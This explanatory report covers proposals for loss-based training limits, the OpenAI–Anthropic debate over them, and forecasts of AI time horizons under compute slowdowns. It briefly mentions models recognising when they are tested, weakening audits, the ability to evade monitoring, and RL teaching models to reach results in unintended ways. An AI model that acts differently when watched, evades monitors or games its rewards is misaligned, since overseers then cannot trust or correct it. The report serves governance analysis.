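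*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal that developers commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and a further limit and milestone would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects that as loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, existing ways of auditing models will work less well and models will more often recognise when someone is testing them.

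If the first limit were 0.70, OpenAI could reach it from 0.76 in less than five months at the fast rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, or in a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4. The compute needed is even less certain, because nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach. With Hoffmann's exponent, the step takes about 1.7 times the effective compute if the floor is zero, 5.5 times if it is 0.5 and 21 times if it is 0.6. KIberblick reports that Pachocki concedes this problem. Close to the floor, a tiny fall in loss could represent a very large step, so evenly spaced limits would not correspond to equal increases in risk.

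Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. With 30% more tokens for the same file, a loss of 0.76 would come out as 0.58, so a company could cross a limit of 0.68 without its model predicting the file any better. Measuring loss per byte of text, as Magic did, would solve this, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy, though the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

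Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in response, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's summary, loss misses most of what RL adds, developers can shift it, and limiting it would encourage them to put more effort into RL, which could be more dangerous. The last drawback is the most serious, because the limit could then make matters worse. One plausible reason RL could be more dangerous is that it rewards a model for results, which can teach it to get them in ways its developer didn't intend.

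Kaplan would instead track a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and keep cooperating with outside auditors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar measures, including how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but harder to turn into a single limit. Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but named no concrete alternative to loss.

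Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki's proposal includes "other measurements", and Kaplan objects to using loss as the only basis for a limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR supports tracking loss and hopes other companies will publish theirs, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, raises a more basic objection. If companies stop training stronger models but keep improving their methods threefold a year, after two years they could train a model with nine times the effective compute on the same chips. The pause would end in a sudden jump in capability, or a rival could steal the methods and make the jump first. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute, including the compute used for research. Davidmanheim agrees that limiting pretraining alone isn't enough, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures.

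A company gives up less by agreeing to a limit when its next model would earn little. Agreement should therefore be easiest if progress stalls or overshoots what customers need, and hardest if better models keep earning more, which is when governments would most want a limit.

### Forecasts if compute grows more slowly

Inputs may also grow more slowly, for example because of a power shortage. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how long that would delay AI agents that can do long tasks. They assume that a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, depends on training compute and methods, and that progress in methods depends on investment in compute. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, their model implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that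 of compute. They also report limited experimental evidence consistent with this.

One estimate, based on OpenAI's projection of its own compute, is that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the old trend had continued. METR's researchers had expected a milder effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they thought compute limits would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in methods would partly make up for it.

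The proportional rule can be applied to the power shortage discussed earlier, in which training compute grows twofold a year instead of 4.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 46% of the usual speed, so each doubling takes 2.2 times as long. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks of about a work week half the time. If their 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as METR's earlier ratio suggests, they need about 4.4 more doublings to reach a work month of 167 hours at 80% reliability:

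| Doubling time before the slowdown | Wait if compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year | Wait if it grows twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 2.6 years | 5.5 years |

The faster trend of 2026 is hard to reconcile with the rule. For time horizons to double every 3.6 months instead of every 7, compute would have had to grow about 19-fold a year, but Epoch AI still expects training compute to grow four- to fivefold. RL compute may have grown that quickly for a while because it started from so little. If so, time horizons should grow more slowly again once RL becomes expensive, and the delays that Whitfill and colleagues predict would still happen, but later.

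The other possibility is that AI itself has sped up research. METR's researchers expected in 2025 that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. The best models now have time horizons that long, and METR has since found that AI was behind most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software alone can't drive a runaway acceleration, so their model would overstate the delay if better methods came to depend less on extra compute. Their seven-year estimate is a reasonable warning about how long a compute shortage could delay progress, but that assumption looks weaker now than when they made it.
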